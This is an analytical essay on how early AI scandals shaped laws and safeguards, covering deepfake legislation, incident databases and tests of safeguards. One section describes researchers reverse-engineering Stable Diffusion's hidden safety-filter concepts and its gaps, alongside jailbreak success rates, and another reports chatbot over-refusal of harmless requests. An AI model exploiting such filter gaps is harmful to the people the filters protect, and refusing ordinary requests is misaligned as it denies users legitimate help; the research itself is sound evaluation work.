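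In August 2026, half a century after the first guidelines, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all laboratory biohazards, including natural germs that cause human disease. A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the draft would also speed up approval for several kinds of low-risk work and stop covering genetically modified plants. The guidelines' omission of natural germs left only a partial gap, because a federal safety manual covers them and federal law has controlled the most dangerous ones since the 1990s. Still, Asilomar is good evidence that rules can keep focusing on a new technique and neglect an older, deadlier hazard even without a scandal.

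### Silk Road and bitcoin's customers

Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without a bank, dates from 2009. Silk Road, an online market where people used bitcoin to buy illegal drugs and other goods, opened in 2011. In March 2013 the US Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, issued guidance requiring companies that exchange virtual currency to register and follow rules against money laundering. US agencies shut down Silk Road that October.

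Silk Road was already notorious when FinCEN issued its guidance, so the guidance passes ORDER on dates, but Silk Road probably wasn't the reason for it. Prosecutors had charged an earlier digital currency, e-gold, with money laundering in 2007, and FinCEN was applying an existing law. It would very likely have issued similar guidance anyway.

Customers also lost money when Mt. Gox, a bitcoin exchange in Tokyo, filed for bankruptcy in February 2014 after reporting a loss of more than $460 million. That May, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its review *Virtual Currencies* (2014). GAO found that the agencies' joint working groups dealt mainly with money laundering and other crime and had not focused on consumer protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau generally took no part in them. Goodwin's *GAO Report Consumer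 Protections Against Virtual Currency Risks Still Lacking* (2014) reports the bureau's explanation that risks to consumers had been slower to emerge than concerns about crime.

This is unusually direct evidence for NEGLECT, because an official auditor, GAO, looked at who was attending which meetings. The neglect was only partial, since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already charged a man in 2013 with defrauding investors through a bitcoin scheme. GAO recommended that the bureau join the relevant groups, and marked the recommendation as implemented after the bureau had joined three by April 2015. Attending meetings did not recover customers' losses, however, and no federal rule required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own.

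From 2015, New York required virtual currency companies to get a licence, hold in full what they owed customers, and guard against money laundering. FTX, one of the world's largest exchanges, had no such licence and didn't serve New Yorkers. It collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let his own trading firm use customers' deposits. FTX's American branch had met the early requirement to register with FinCEN, but that requirement didn't protect deposits.

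Japan's first big bitcoin scandal was the loss of customers' deposits at Mt. Gox. In 2016 its legislators required exchanges to register and to keep customers' assets apart from their own, and they tightened the rules after thieves robbed another exchange in 2018. When FTX failed, its Japanese subsidiary still had its customers' assets, and it reopened withdrawals in February 2023. Most other FTX customers waited about two years longer. Japan responded to its first scandal by protecting deposits, while a country whose first scandal was about drugs went after criminals. The theory of lasting early effects predicts this difference.

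Comparing Japan with the United States can't prove that crypto's first notorious misuse shaped its rules. Mt. Gox was in Tokyo, so Japanese officials had to deal with its failure whatever they thought of bitcoin. American regulators also delayed because the SEC and the derivatives regulator disagreed about which of them was responsible for crypto, and Congress didn't settle the question. FTX's main exchange was in the Bahamas and officially barred Americans, so a US rule would have covered only some of the losses. The US focus on money laundering clearly came at customers' expense in 2013 and 2014, but it is a weak explanation for the gap in customer protection that remained in 2022. Congress's first major law on crypto, in July 2025, requires companies that issue stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency, to hold full reserves.

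### What separated broad rules from narrow ones

A few cases, all chosen by people who knew how they ended, can only suggest explanations. Having a bill drafted before the scandal seems to help legislators pass broader rules. The drug law reached far beyond thalidomide because Kefauver's staff had spent years collecting complaints about the industry. But the same bill's price provisions didn't survive, so a draft may help most when the scandal gives legislators a reason to ignore the draft's opponents.

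An existing regulator's remit probably affects how broad the new rules are. The FDA was responsible for medicines in general, and its new powers applied to all of them. FinCEN was responsible for financial crime, so its guidance dealt with crime. Two of the AI cases fit this pattern. South Korea's privacy commission fined Lee Luda's maker over personal data, and the FCC's ruling after the Biden robocall covered automated calls but not a live caller who uses a cloned voice.

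A duty to review seems to correct how strict a rule is more readily than what it covers. NIH loosened its containment rules within three years but took fifty years to propose including natural germs. Its committee saw many recombinant DNA experiments and learned that most were harmless, but nobody had to send it experiments that the guidelines left out. A company that reviews its chatbot's refusals could also miss gaps in what its rules cover, since its logs would contain the requests its filters caught and little about harms it had never defined.

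Researchers could test all three suggestions on a list of scandals compiled without regard to what followed, including those that led to nothing. For each scandal, they would need to record whether a draft rule existed beforehand, which regulator was responsible, and whether anyone had to revisit the rule.

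## Counts of laws, policies and incidents, set against the size of the harms

Nobody has compiled such a list of scandals, but several groups have counted laws, policy documents and reported incidents. These counts include obscure laws as well as famous ones. They are relevant to NEGLECT only when compared with an independent measure of harm, and few good measures exist.

### State deepfake laws by year and subject

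Ballotpedia, a reference site on American politics, tracks state laws on deepfakes. According to Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026), 48 states had laws on pornographic deepfakes by late July 2026, and 33 had laws on political ones. States passed 87 percent of their deepfake laws in 2024 or later.

Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 174 deepfake laws since 2019, 82 percent of them from 2024 or the first half of 2025. That leaves about 31 laws from 2019 to 2023, or roughly six a year nationwide. In 2025, states passed 64 by 10 July.

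Most of the laws came more than six years after the 2017 scandal, which is evidence against the idea that the scandal shaped the law by itself. If it had, Downs's account of the attention cycle predicts that most would have come within a few years, while the public was still alarmed. By the time they came, image generators had become cheap and easy to use, girls had found fake nudes of themselves circulating at school, and the Swift images and the Biden robocall had both made news in the first month of an election year. Counting laws can't separate the effects of these causes, because they arrived almost together.

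The scandal could still have had a slower influence if legislators in 2024 copied the wording of the 2019 laws. Comparing the texts would test whether they did.

The count also makes 2017 look more like a beginning than it was. Ballotpedia starts counting in 2019, when state legislators first introduced bills that used the word "deepfake". But Congress had banned computer-generated sexual images of children in 1996, and rewrote the ban in 2003 after the Supreme Court found parts of it too broad. States passed similar laws from the 1990s on, and Ballotpedia leaves these out.

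Of the 64 laws from the first half of 2025, 42 dealt with sexual deepfakes, nine with the technology companies that make the tools or host the results, and eight with political communications. A law can count under more than one subject. In the same months, the number of states with a law on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45, so many of the 42 must have come from states that already had one or that passed several at once. Some states had covered only images of children or only images of adults. By July 2026, 36 states covered both.

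The number of states with a law also becomes less informative as it nears 50. Between July 2025 and July 2026, it rose by three for sexual deepfakes and by five for political ones. Few states still lacked a law on sexual deepfakes, so the smaller increase there is not good evidence that legislators had turned their attention to elections.

Bills are a better guide than enacted laws to what legislators wanted, since they include proposals that failed. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024. Most concerned political or sexual content, and the number of bills surged in 2024. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counted 301 deepfake bills in 2025, nearly as many as in the previous six years combined, though the two counts may use different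 definitions of a deepfake bill.

Governors signed 68 of those 301 bills, or 23 percent. Fewer than 11 percent of all state AI bills became law that year, as did nine of 83 on AI in healthcare. Deepfake bills seem unusually easy to pass. By Ballotpedia's count, Republican-controlled states had passed 80 of the 174 laws and Democratic-controlled states 69, and 83 laws had sponsors from both parties. This fits Birkland's observation that events lead to law when they have visible victims and little organised opposition. Deepfake pornography would have both even if it had not been the technology's first notorious use.

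Legislators passed election deepfake laws against a harm that was neither the first notorious use nor, as far as anyone could tell, very common. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for such laws, counted five states with them before 2024 and 20 more by the spring of 2025. According to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), 25 states were considering new proposals that year despite little evidence that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people had feared. The laws may have deterred some fakes, but many states had no such law in 2024, and the feared wave of fakes didn't come there either.

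### What federal documents mention

The US government was working out its AI policy in the years just after Tay and the first deepfakes, so its documents are a good place to apply TRACE. Schiff examined 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had listed as key to its AI strategy, recorded every focusing event they mentioned, and classed nearly 96 percent of these events as "traditional".

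Schiff's "traditional" category included technical advances, experts' warnings and computers' victories in games, as well as economic and geopolitical events. The other category contained only protests and scandals or disasters. Ten of the 63 documents mentioned an event in that second category, while 40 mentioned a traditional one, so the figure mainly measures how rarely officials cited a scandal.

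Yet 57 of the documents discussed ethics. Federal officials could evidently write about fairness, privacy and trust without pointing to a particular event. Schiff had expected the documents to mention more scandals, given the press coverage of wrongful arrests and biased hiring software, and suggests that agencies may be less inclined than legislators to mention them. The documents came mostly from the executive branch, so they leave out hearings such as the one at which Citron described the attack on Ayyub. Schiff also did all the classifying alone, so nobody knows how often another reader would have agreed.

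A later and much larger study, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), also included documents from Congress. Its 684 federal documents date from January 2020 to January 2026, and some are bills that never passed. The researchers used an AI model to judge how fully each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy, after comparing several models with expert reviewers on six documents.

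The documents most often covered the security and robustness of AI systems and governance failures. They rarely discussed environmental damage, the devaluing of human work, or what might happen when many AI agents interact. When a document mentioned a risk, it usually did so in no more than a few sentences.

Hung and colleagues then compared this coverage with a survey of 272 experts, who rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. They converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. For example, if experts rated healthcare 4 for some risk, which converts to 0.75, and 30 percent of the documents on that risk mentioned healthcare, the gap would be 0.45. Finance and healthcare had less coverage than their ratings would suggest, while public administration and national security had a lot.

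Only the ranking of these gaps is informative. Their sizes mean little, because documents on any one subject seldom mention most sectors, so nearly every sector has a gap. The documents also exclude general laws that apply to AI without naming it. Banks and hospitals are already subject to many such laws, which may be why Congress has written less about AI in those sectors.

Hateful chatbots and sexual images don't lead the federal list, as they would if the government had fixated on the first scandals. Jailbreaks would probably count under security, but so would ordinary attacks on government computers. But none of the neglected risks has had a sudden, visible event with identifiable victims, and theories of focusing events predict that governments will overlook harms that lack such an event.

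### What companies and researchers cover least

The strongest sign that Tay's kind of harm remained a priority comes from the companies' own technical documents. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for safety topics in the documents that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, published with their models from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the start. Cybersecurity and weapons grew in importance over the last two years of the period. Harm to users' mental health or thinking skills got much less attention than any of these.

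Chalkidis and Søgaard found the same pattern in research when they searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences. More than 2,000 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned cognitive or mental health. Two dealt with addiction to AI systems, and none with people losing skills because they rely on them.

A keyword search probably undercounts the work on such harms. For example, a paper on sycophancy may be directly relevant to users in crisis without mentioning mental health in its abstract. But the count would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion.

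Chalkidis and Søgaard propose five causes for the pattern. Companies have to obey existing laws, and they want products that customers find comfortable. Offensive text is easier to recognise than a slow loss of skill, and researchers can publish faster on problems that already have data and tests. Academics also tend to follow the industry's interests. Chalkidis and Søgaard present these causes as their judgement, not as findings, and they don't include a first scandal, though one could work through two of the causes. Tay gave researchers an early reason to build data sets of offensive language, and once those existed, the next paper was easier to write. This is the kind of increasing return that Pierson describes, and it could affect a safety researcher's choice of topic in 2025 even if the researcher never thought about Tay.

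*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that corporate AI research also paid little attention to what happens once a product is in use, particularly in medicine and finance and on subjects such as misinformation and AI's influence on behaviour. The paper attributed this partly to commercial motives and partly to a habit of treating safety as a property of the model alone, although the filters and moderation around the model matter too.

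### What incident databases can and can't count

People who claim that some other harm is bigger than the notorious one usually cite incident databases. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read 499 reported incidents from two such databases and recorded who was harmed and what went wrong. In 198 of them, about 40 percent, someone had used the system maliciously, mostly to make deepfakes. Only 19 involved a system misbehaving because of an adversarial prompt, the category that includes jailbreaks. Most of the people harmed had not been using the system.

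Jailbreaks are therefore a small part of the reported harm, as Google's researchers also found when they counted misuse. Li and colleagues warn that news reports may over-represent deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand, and under-represent problems inside companies. The databases define an incident as a single event, so a gradual harm such as dependence on a chatbot rarely qualifies.

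The databases' categories also affect the counts. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, wanted to know how often AI had hurt workers, but the AI Incident Database had no way to select such cases. Ledford had to search the news reports for words such as "firing" and "scheduling", then read the results, and ended with 57 incidents out of 721. Someone using only the database's own labels could easily have concluded that harm to workers was negligible.

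The news reports in the database are more informative about how people react to harm. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents. In 9.4 percent, nobody could identify who had made the AI system or who had used it, and four-fifths of these cases involved deepfakes. The database's editors had recorded public responses to 48 incidents, and cases with no known maker or user made up 29 percent of them, three times their share of the whole database. The fake nudes at a New Jersey high school had 21 reports of responses by parents, police, the school and legislators.

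Richards and colleagues infer that people demand new laws when no responsible company can be found. Microsoft could apologise for Tay and withdraw it, but a parent in New Jersey could complain only to the school and the state. This would explain why sexual deepfakes led to many laws and offensive chatbots to few, even if the 2017 scandal had no lasting effect. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from only 14 of 48 incidents (29 percent).

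### News reports against crash reports

In one field, self-driving cars, researchers can check the news against a better record. California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days and to state how many miles the cars have driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with incidents from the AI Incident Database, and borrows methods that health agencies use when they have only patchy data on a disease.

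The two records hardly moved together. The correlation between the monthly numbers was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", once from the news and once from the crash reports. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

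(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means that two records agree no more often than chance, so 0.062 is close to no agreement.

The test was somewhat unfair to the news-based count. The database had no incidents in more than half the months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the phases could not match in those months. The database also includes crashes of Teslas that a driver was supervising, which California doesn't count as self-driving. But neither point justifies reading a trend in harm directly from a news-based count. The count of news incidents was flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the cars were driving many more miles, so the rate per mile may have been falling.

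### Twenty-two policies and the number of deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues next studied deepfakes, for which no mandatory record exists. They took 296 incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 and estimated how many to expect each month from the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, Google searches for "deepfake", and a trend over time. They counted a month as high risk if it had more incidents than expected. They listed 22 governance events, from state laws to international declarations, and compared the risk in the three months before each event with the risk in the three months after.

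Risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020. It did not fall significantly after the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI safety summit in November 2023, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Abraham and colleagues conclude that rules can work when they bind a platform that can enforce them, but that broad frameworks don't reach anonymous people who have already downloaded the software.

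That conclusion is plausible, and it matches what happened when Grok's makers changed their product under legal pressure, but the TikTok result is weak support for it. The database had only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, or about one per three-month window, so a single news story more or less could produce the drop.

Some results from the same method shouldn't be taken at face value. Risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations after Facebook launched a competition to build deepfake detectors in December 2019. The launch fell within about five weeks of California's two deepfake laws taking effect and Facebook's own ban, so the windows overlap and the method can't separate the events' effects. A group of labelling rules platforms introduced in 2024 had no significant effect, so the contrast between platforms and frameworks depends almost entirely on TikTok. Abraham and colleagues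 say the comparisons show association, not cause.

Their date for the turning point has a more definite problem. They found that deepfake risk rose to a permanently higher level in March 2022, and said that this coincided with the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's code repository to 28 May 2023, fourteen months later. FaceFusion, which one of Roop's contributors developed, followed that summer. The study's appendix also links Roop to a surge of deepfakes in 2023.

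Neither program can have caused a change in March 2022. That month, hackers broke into a Ukrainian news site and posted a fake video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, and the coverage may have made editors and journalists more alert to deepfakes. The date is also uncertain. When Abraham and colleagues varied their assumptions about how quickly old software falls out of use, the break came as early as September 2021. In a more detailed version of their model, the period of highest risk began in January 2023, when the average rose from fewer than one incident a month to nearly seven. That date better matches the spread of easy-to-use image and voice generators, though it still comes before Roop.

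The finding that deepfake incidents became much more common around 2022 or 2023 still holds. It also helps explain the timing of the state laws, which legislators started passing in large numbers about a year later. On this evidence, the laws followed the growth of the harm more closely than they followed the original scandal.

### Surveys, losses and messages to chatbots

Outside the news, the best figures on sexual deepfakes come from surveys. The ten-country survey that the *International AI Safety Report* cites found that 2.2 percent of adults had been victims. Thorn, an American child-safety charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report. About one in 17 said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them, and one in eight knew someone this had happened to. Young people may be more at risk, as the school cases suggest, but deepfake apps also spread between the two surveys,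 which could explain some of the difference.

A few wrong answers can distort a small survey percentage. If one in a hundred non-victims ticked "yes" through carelessness or misunderstanding, a true rate of 1.2 percent would appear as 2.2 percent. Surveys also miss victims, since many never learn that the images exist.

Official figures can mislead too. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives reports of child sexual abuse material from technology companies in the United States, received 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Most of the 2025 reports later turned out to have come from Amazon, which had been checking the data it collected to train its models. The increase was mainly a result of one company's searching, so it is weak evidence of how many people were generating new images.

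Americans told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) they lost $2.95 billion in 2024 to impostors, including people who claimed to be from a bank or the government, or to be a relative in trouble. Most of these frauds probably needed no AI. The FBI began to report complaints involving AI separately for 2025, when it received about 22,000 of them. The reported losses were about $893 million, around 4 percent of all internet crime losses reported to the FBI that year. The true share may be higher, since someone deceived by a cloned voice may never find out that it was a clone.

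Nobody has a comparable figure for people harmed by chatbots, but OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

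These people were not necessarily harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got useful help. Measuring the harm would require knowing how often the chatbot's replies made things worse, and no such figure exists. If they did so for only one in a thousand of the 1.2 million, that would be 1,200 people a week. Ten papers a year at the main conferences is very little research for a problem that could be this large. This is the clearest case of NEGLECT in any of the counts, at least for research, though the counts don't show that Tay or jailbreaks caused it.

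### Sexual deepfakes and fraud compared

Sexual deepfakes and fraud are the best pair to compare directly, because each has a count of laws, a count of incidents and some outside measure of harm.

| Measure | Sexual deepfakes | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| State deepfake laws, January to 10 July 2025 | 42 | 8 at most |
| New entries in the AI Incident Database, February to July 2026 | 23 | 49 |
| People affected | 2.2 percent of adults in ten countries, ever | About 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 |
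| Reported losses | No official figure | About $893 million in 2025 |

Ballotpedia's category for fraud, extortion and consumer protection wasn't among the three most common subjects, so it can have had at most eight laws. Legislators therefore passed at least five laws on sexual deepfakes for each one on fraud, while the incident database had about two cases of fraud for each one of sexual imagery. Sexual deepfakes had at least eleven times as many laws per reported incident as fraud did, which, taken alone, looks like strong evidence of fixation.

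Counting people gives a different answer. If 2.2 percent of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States have been victims of sexual deepfakes, that is 5.7 million people. Spread over the six years from 2018 to 2023, it comes to about 950,000 a year, some 43 times the number who complained to the FBI about fraud involving AI. By this measure, five laws on sexual deepfakes for every one on AI fraud would be too few.

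The gap shrinks under other reasonable assumptions. If careless answers inflated the survey and the true rate was 1.2 percent, the number of victims falls to about 520,000 a year. Complaints also undercount fraud, since a study by an FTC economist found that fewer than 5 percent of victims had complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau. If the same holds for fraud involving AI, 22,000 complaints would imply at least 440,000 victims. The two harms would then affect similar numbers of people, and the difference in laws would look large again.

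The comparison can support fixation, its opposite or neither, depending on how many victims don't report. Better data on victims would narrow the range, but several problems would remain. The survey covers respondents' whole lifetimes, while the FBI's count covers a single year. There is no common unit for comparing the theft of $20,000 with a fake nude that a whole school has seen. The number of laws is also a poor measure of how well a state has dealt with a subject, since a state with one good law doesn't need five.

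Even a well-run system shouldn't pass laws in proportion to harm, because fraud was already a crime everywhere and sexual deepfakes often were not. Most of the companies that could stop a fraudulent call or payment also answer largely to federal regulators, so counts of state laws miss much of the response to fraud. Nobody has yet counted the duties imposed on companies in response to each harm.

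Comparing counts over time avoids some of these difficulties, because the same distortions are likely to affect each year's count. Fraud was the largest group of new incidents in both halves of the period from February to July 2026. If legislators respond to current harms, fraud bills should make up a growing share of the deepfake bills that states consider in 2027, particularly bills that place duties on companies selling voice cloning. If sexual images still account for two-thirds of new laws after nearly every state has laws covering such images of both adults and children, the case for fixation will be much stronger than it is now.

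## Tests of the safeguards: what they stop and what they miss

To find out whether a safeguard such as a filter, detector or complaints form works, someone has to try it on known cases and record what happens. Counts of laws and incidents can't show this. Researchers have tested several safeguards connected with offensive chatbots, deepfakes and dangerous requests. Developers have since replaced many of the systems involved, so results from before 2025 are better evidence of how early safeguards were designed than of how current ones perform.

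### An image filter that looked for nudity

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. It came with a safety filter that the developers had barely documented. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the published code to determine how the filter worked.

The filter passes each finished picture to CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The filter compares this embedding with 17 stored ones, each representing a forbidden concept. If the similarity to any of them exceeds a set threshold, the user gets a black image. Three more stored embeddings represent especially sensitive concepts, and the filter applies stricter thresholds to any picture that resembles one of them.

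The developers had published the stored embeddings but not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of candidate words through CLIP and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 forbidden concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, and in the researchers' trials the filter blocked no violent pictures. The three especially sensitive concepts were all depictions of children, but they only tightened the check for sexual content, so they did nothing to stop violent pictures of children.

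The filter missed some sexual pictures and blocked some harmless ones. When the researchers asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 images. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. In a much larger test, *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reported 4,620 blacked-out images, 1.76 percent of the total, which implies about 262,000 images in all. Some of the blacked-out images came from the prompt "system clock". Other prompts were sexual, and the filter was right to block some of the results, so the percentage isn't an error rate.

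Stable Diffusion's filter covered sex and not violence. Its developers seem to have been thinking of pornography in general, and of child abuse images in particular, both of which worried people long before 2017, rather than of deepfake pornography, the first scandal. The victims of that scandal were real, identifiable women, and the filter had no check for whether a picture showed a real person. It tried to block a nude of an imaginary adult but allowed a realistic fake of a politician. OpenAI's rival generator DALL·E prohibited realistic pictures of real individuals at the time.

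Haste may also have contributed. Stability AI released the model to the public 12 days after announcing a controlled release to researchers. Developers added the filter to the code only three days before the public release. LAION, the group that compiled the model's training images, had a list of sexual concepts ready to use. The developers told Rando and colleagues that the filter was far from perfect, and that they had hidden its list of words to spare users explicit material. The researchers thought the reason was fair but did not justify hiding the list, because doing so kept people who built apps on the model from learning what the filter left out.

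Two years later, *ART* (2024) found a similar imbalance in the commercial image generator Midjourney. It had stricter measures against sexual pictures than Stable Diffusion, but harmless prompts could still produce violent ones. DALL·E 3 checked both the prompt and the picture, but it also sometimes returned nudity and blood. These were small case studies, and both companies have since changed their products. The Grok scandal of late 2025 is more recent evidence that companies hadn't solved even the problem of sexual pictures, because a rule against nudity doesn't cover a fake picture of a real woman in a bikini.

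### Toxicity filters and minority dialects

After Tay, researchers worked on "detoxifying" language models, which means making them less likely to produce slurs, threats and abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four methods on GPT-2:

- training the model further on text without abuse
- using a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes
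- combining the model's predictions with those of a second, smaller model
- generating ten continuations and keeping the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

Every method reduced toxic output. The classifier that adjusts the model's internal state also made the model worse at predicting inoffensive tweets, as measured by perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct word. Perplexity rose 2.1-fold on inoffensive tweets in the English typical of white Americans and 4.3-fold on inoffensive tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The average probability therefore fell to about 48 percent of its earlier value on the first group and about 23 percent on the second.

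The results were even worse for African-American English. GPT-2's perplexity on it was already about three times as high as on white Americans' English. When Xu and colleagues strengthened the method that uses a second model, the ratio rose to almost 400. Crowdworkers also compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect. The detoxified models wrote worse continuations for the tweets in African-American English and were especially likely to change the subject.

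The problem came mainly from the training data. All four methods relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The labellers were often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistook it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the words that name them appear often in toxic comments, and a classifier learns to treat those words as a sign of toxicity. Microsoft's Zo, which Xu and colleagues cite as a practical example, avoided Islam because its developers had given it a rule to avoid religion. A detoxified model could end up doing much the same without anyone writing such a rule.

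*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) compared the scores of automatic toxicity detectors with the judgement of human readers. Simple methods easily improved the automatic scores, but they also made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, which the scores did not show. After strong detoxification, when a detector still rated a passage as toxic, human raters often disagreed.

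GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these figures aren't a reliable guide to current chatbots. Perplexity is also an indirect measure, and part of the increase came from detoxifying the models on news-site comments and testing them on tweets. But that mismatch can't explain the gap between groups of tweets. The studies are good evidence that early safeguards against failures like Tay's did hidden harm, and that more of it fell on the people most often targeted by hate speech.

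### Over-refusal and the arithmetic of rare harms

Users notice the downside of a safeguard when a chatbot refuses a reasonable request. *XSTest* (2023) was an early attempt to measure such refusals. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them. *CourtGuard* (2026), which uses the test, gives the example of asking how to "kill a process", which in computing means stopping a program. A chatbot that looks only at the words, rather than what the request means, will refuse.

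In the original test, people sorted every reply into full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. A chatbot that suggested decorating a piñata instead of explaining how to smash it counted as refusing. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extended the method to 580 prompts and added conversations with several turns, because a chatbot may also refuse a harmless question after misreading the earlier turns.

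A November 2026 test shows that the problem remains, at least in research models. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) ran XSTest on a model newly trained to answer unsafe prompts with a fixed refusal. The model refused 152 of the 200 unsafe prompts (76 percent) and 23 of the 250 safe ones (9.2 percent). Another AI model sorted the replies, so some may be mislabeled.

About 87 percent of this model's refusals were justified (152 out of 175), but only because XSTest contains so many unsafe prompts. Harmful requests to a real chatbot are much rarer. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 percent of them and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of the requests it blocks are harmful.

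The result depends much more on the rate of wrong blocks, and on how rare the harm is, than on how many harmful requests the filter catches. Each row below changes one thing about the example:

| Change to the example | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Filter catches every harmful request | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
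| Only 100 requests in a million are harmful | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Filter wrongly blocks 0.1% instead of 1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Second check clears 90% of wrong blocks but also releases 5% of harmful requests | about 900 | 999 | 47% |

The last row resembles OpenAI's filter for biology, in which a slower model rechecks what a fast one flags. In the example, the second check lets through about 50 of the 950 harmful requests that the first flagged, along with about 9,000 harmless ones. This design also keeps the cost down, since the slow model reads only about 11,000 of the million requests.

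Companies seldom publish both how often a filter stops misuse and how often it refuses ordinary requests. Anthropic published both in early 2025 for its constitutional classifiers, which it uses to filter weapons requests. They cut the success rate of computer-generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. If the increase is real, it means about 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. Anthropic was testing its own product, but these rates are far better than a blocklist could achieve.

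Whether a wrong-block rate is acceptable depends on what the filter is for. In the original example, the filter blocks about ten and a half harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. That is easy to defend if the harmful request would have helped someone make a nerve agent, but hard to defend if it would have produced a vulgar joke. Wrong blocks also fall unevenly across users. A filter for biological weapons will mostly affect biology students, and Zo's rule on religion affected Muslims and Jews. A company that reports one average for all users can miss a group whose requests its chatbot routinely refuses.

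### Deepfake detectors and newer fakes

Researchers collected large sets of face swaps to train and compare deepfake detectors, which are programs that score how likely a picture, video or recording is to be fake. By 2024 many detectors were nearly perfect on these standard sets.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested deepfake detectors on fakes that people had come across. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites, in 52 languages. Users had sent most of this material to TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, because they suspected it was made with AI. A team of seven traced each item to its source where possible and labelled it real or fake, leaving out any they couldn't classify.

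They compared detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Perfect detection scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the average for the three openly available detectors that they tested on each kind of material:

| Material | Average AUC on earlier test sets | Average AUC on fakes from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
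| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 |

Chandra and colleagues describe these as falls of 50, 48 and 45 percent, though their own scores for the three video detectors give a fall of about 41 percent. All of these percentages understate the failure, because a detector that guesses scores 0.5. Measured against that baseline, these detectors had lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake.

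Some of the errors are what one would expect from programs trained on face swaps. Two of the video detectors were on average 21 percent less accurate on videos that an AI generator had apparently made from scratch. The detectors also did badly on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, or in which someone had altered an object, a body or the setting.

Commercial detectors did better. The best reached 78 percent accuracy on video, 82 percent on images and 89 percent on audio, although the audio figure is probably too high because the team used commercial detectors to help label the recordings. None reached 90 percent, and Chandra and colleagues think a trained human analyst would reach at least that level. The test was harder than everyday use because people send in items they can't judge for themselves.

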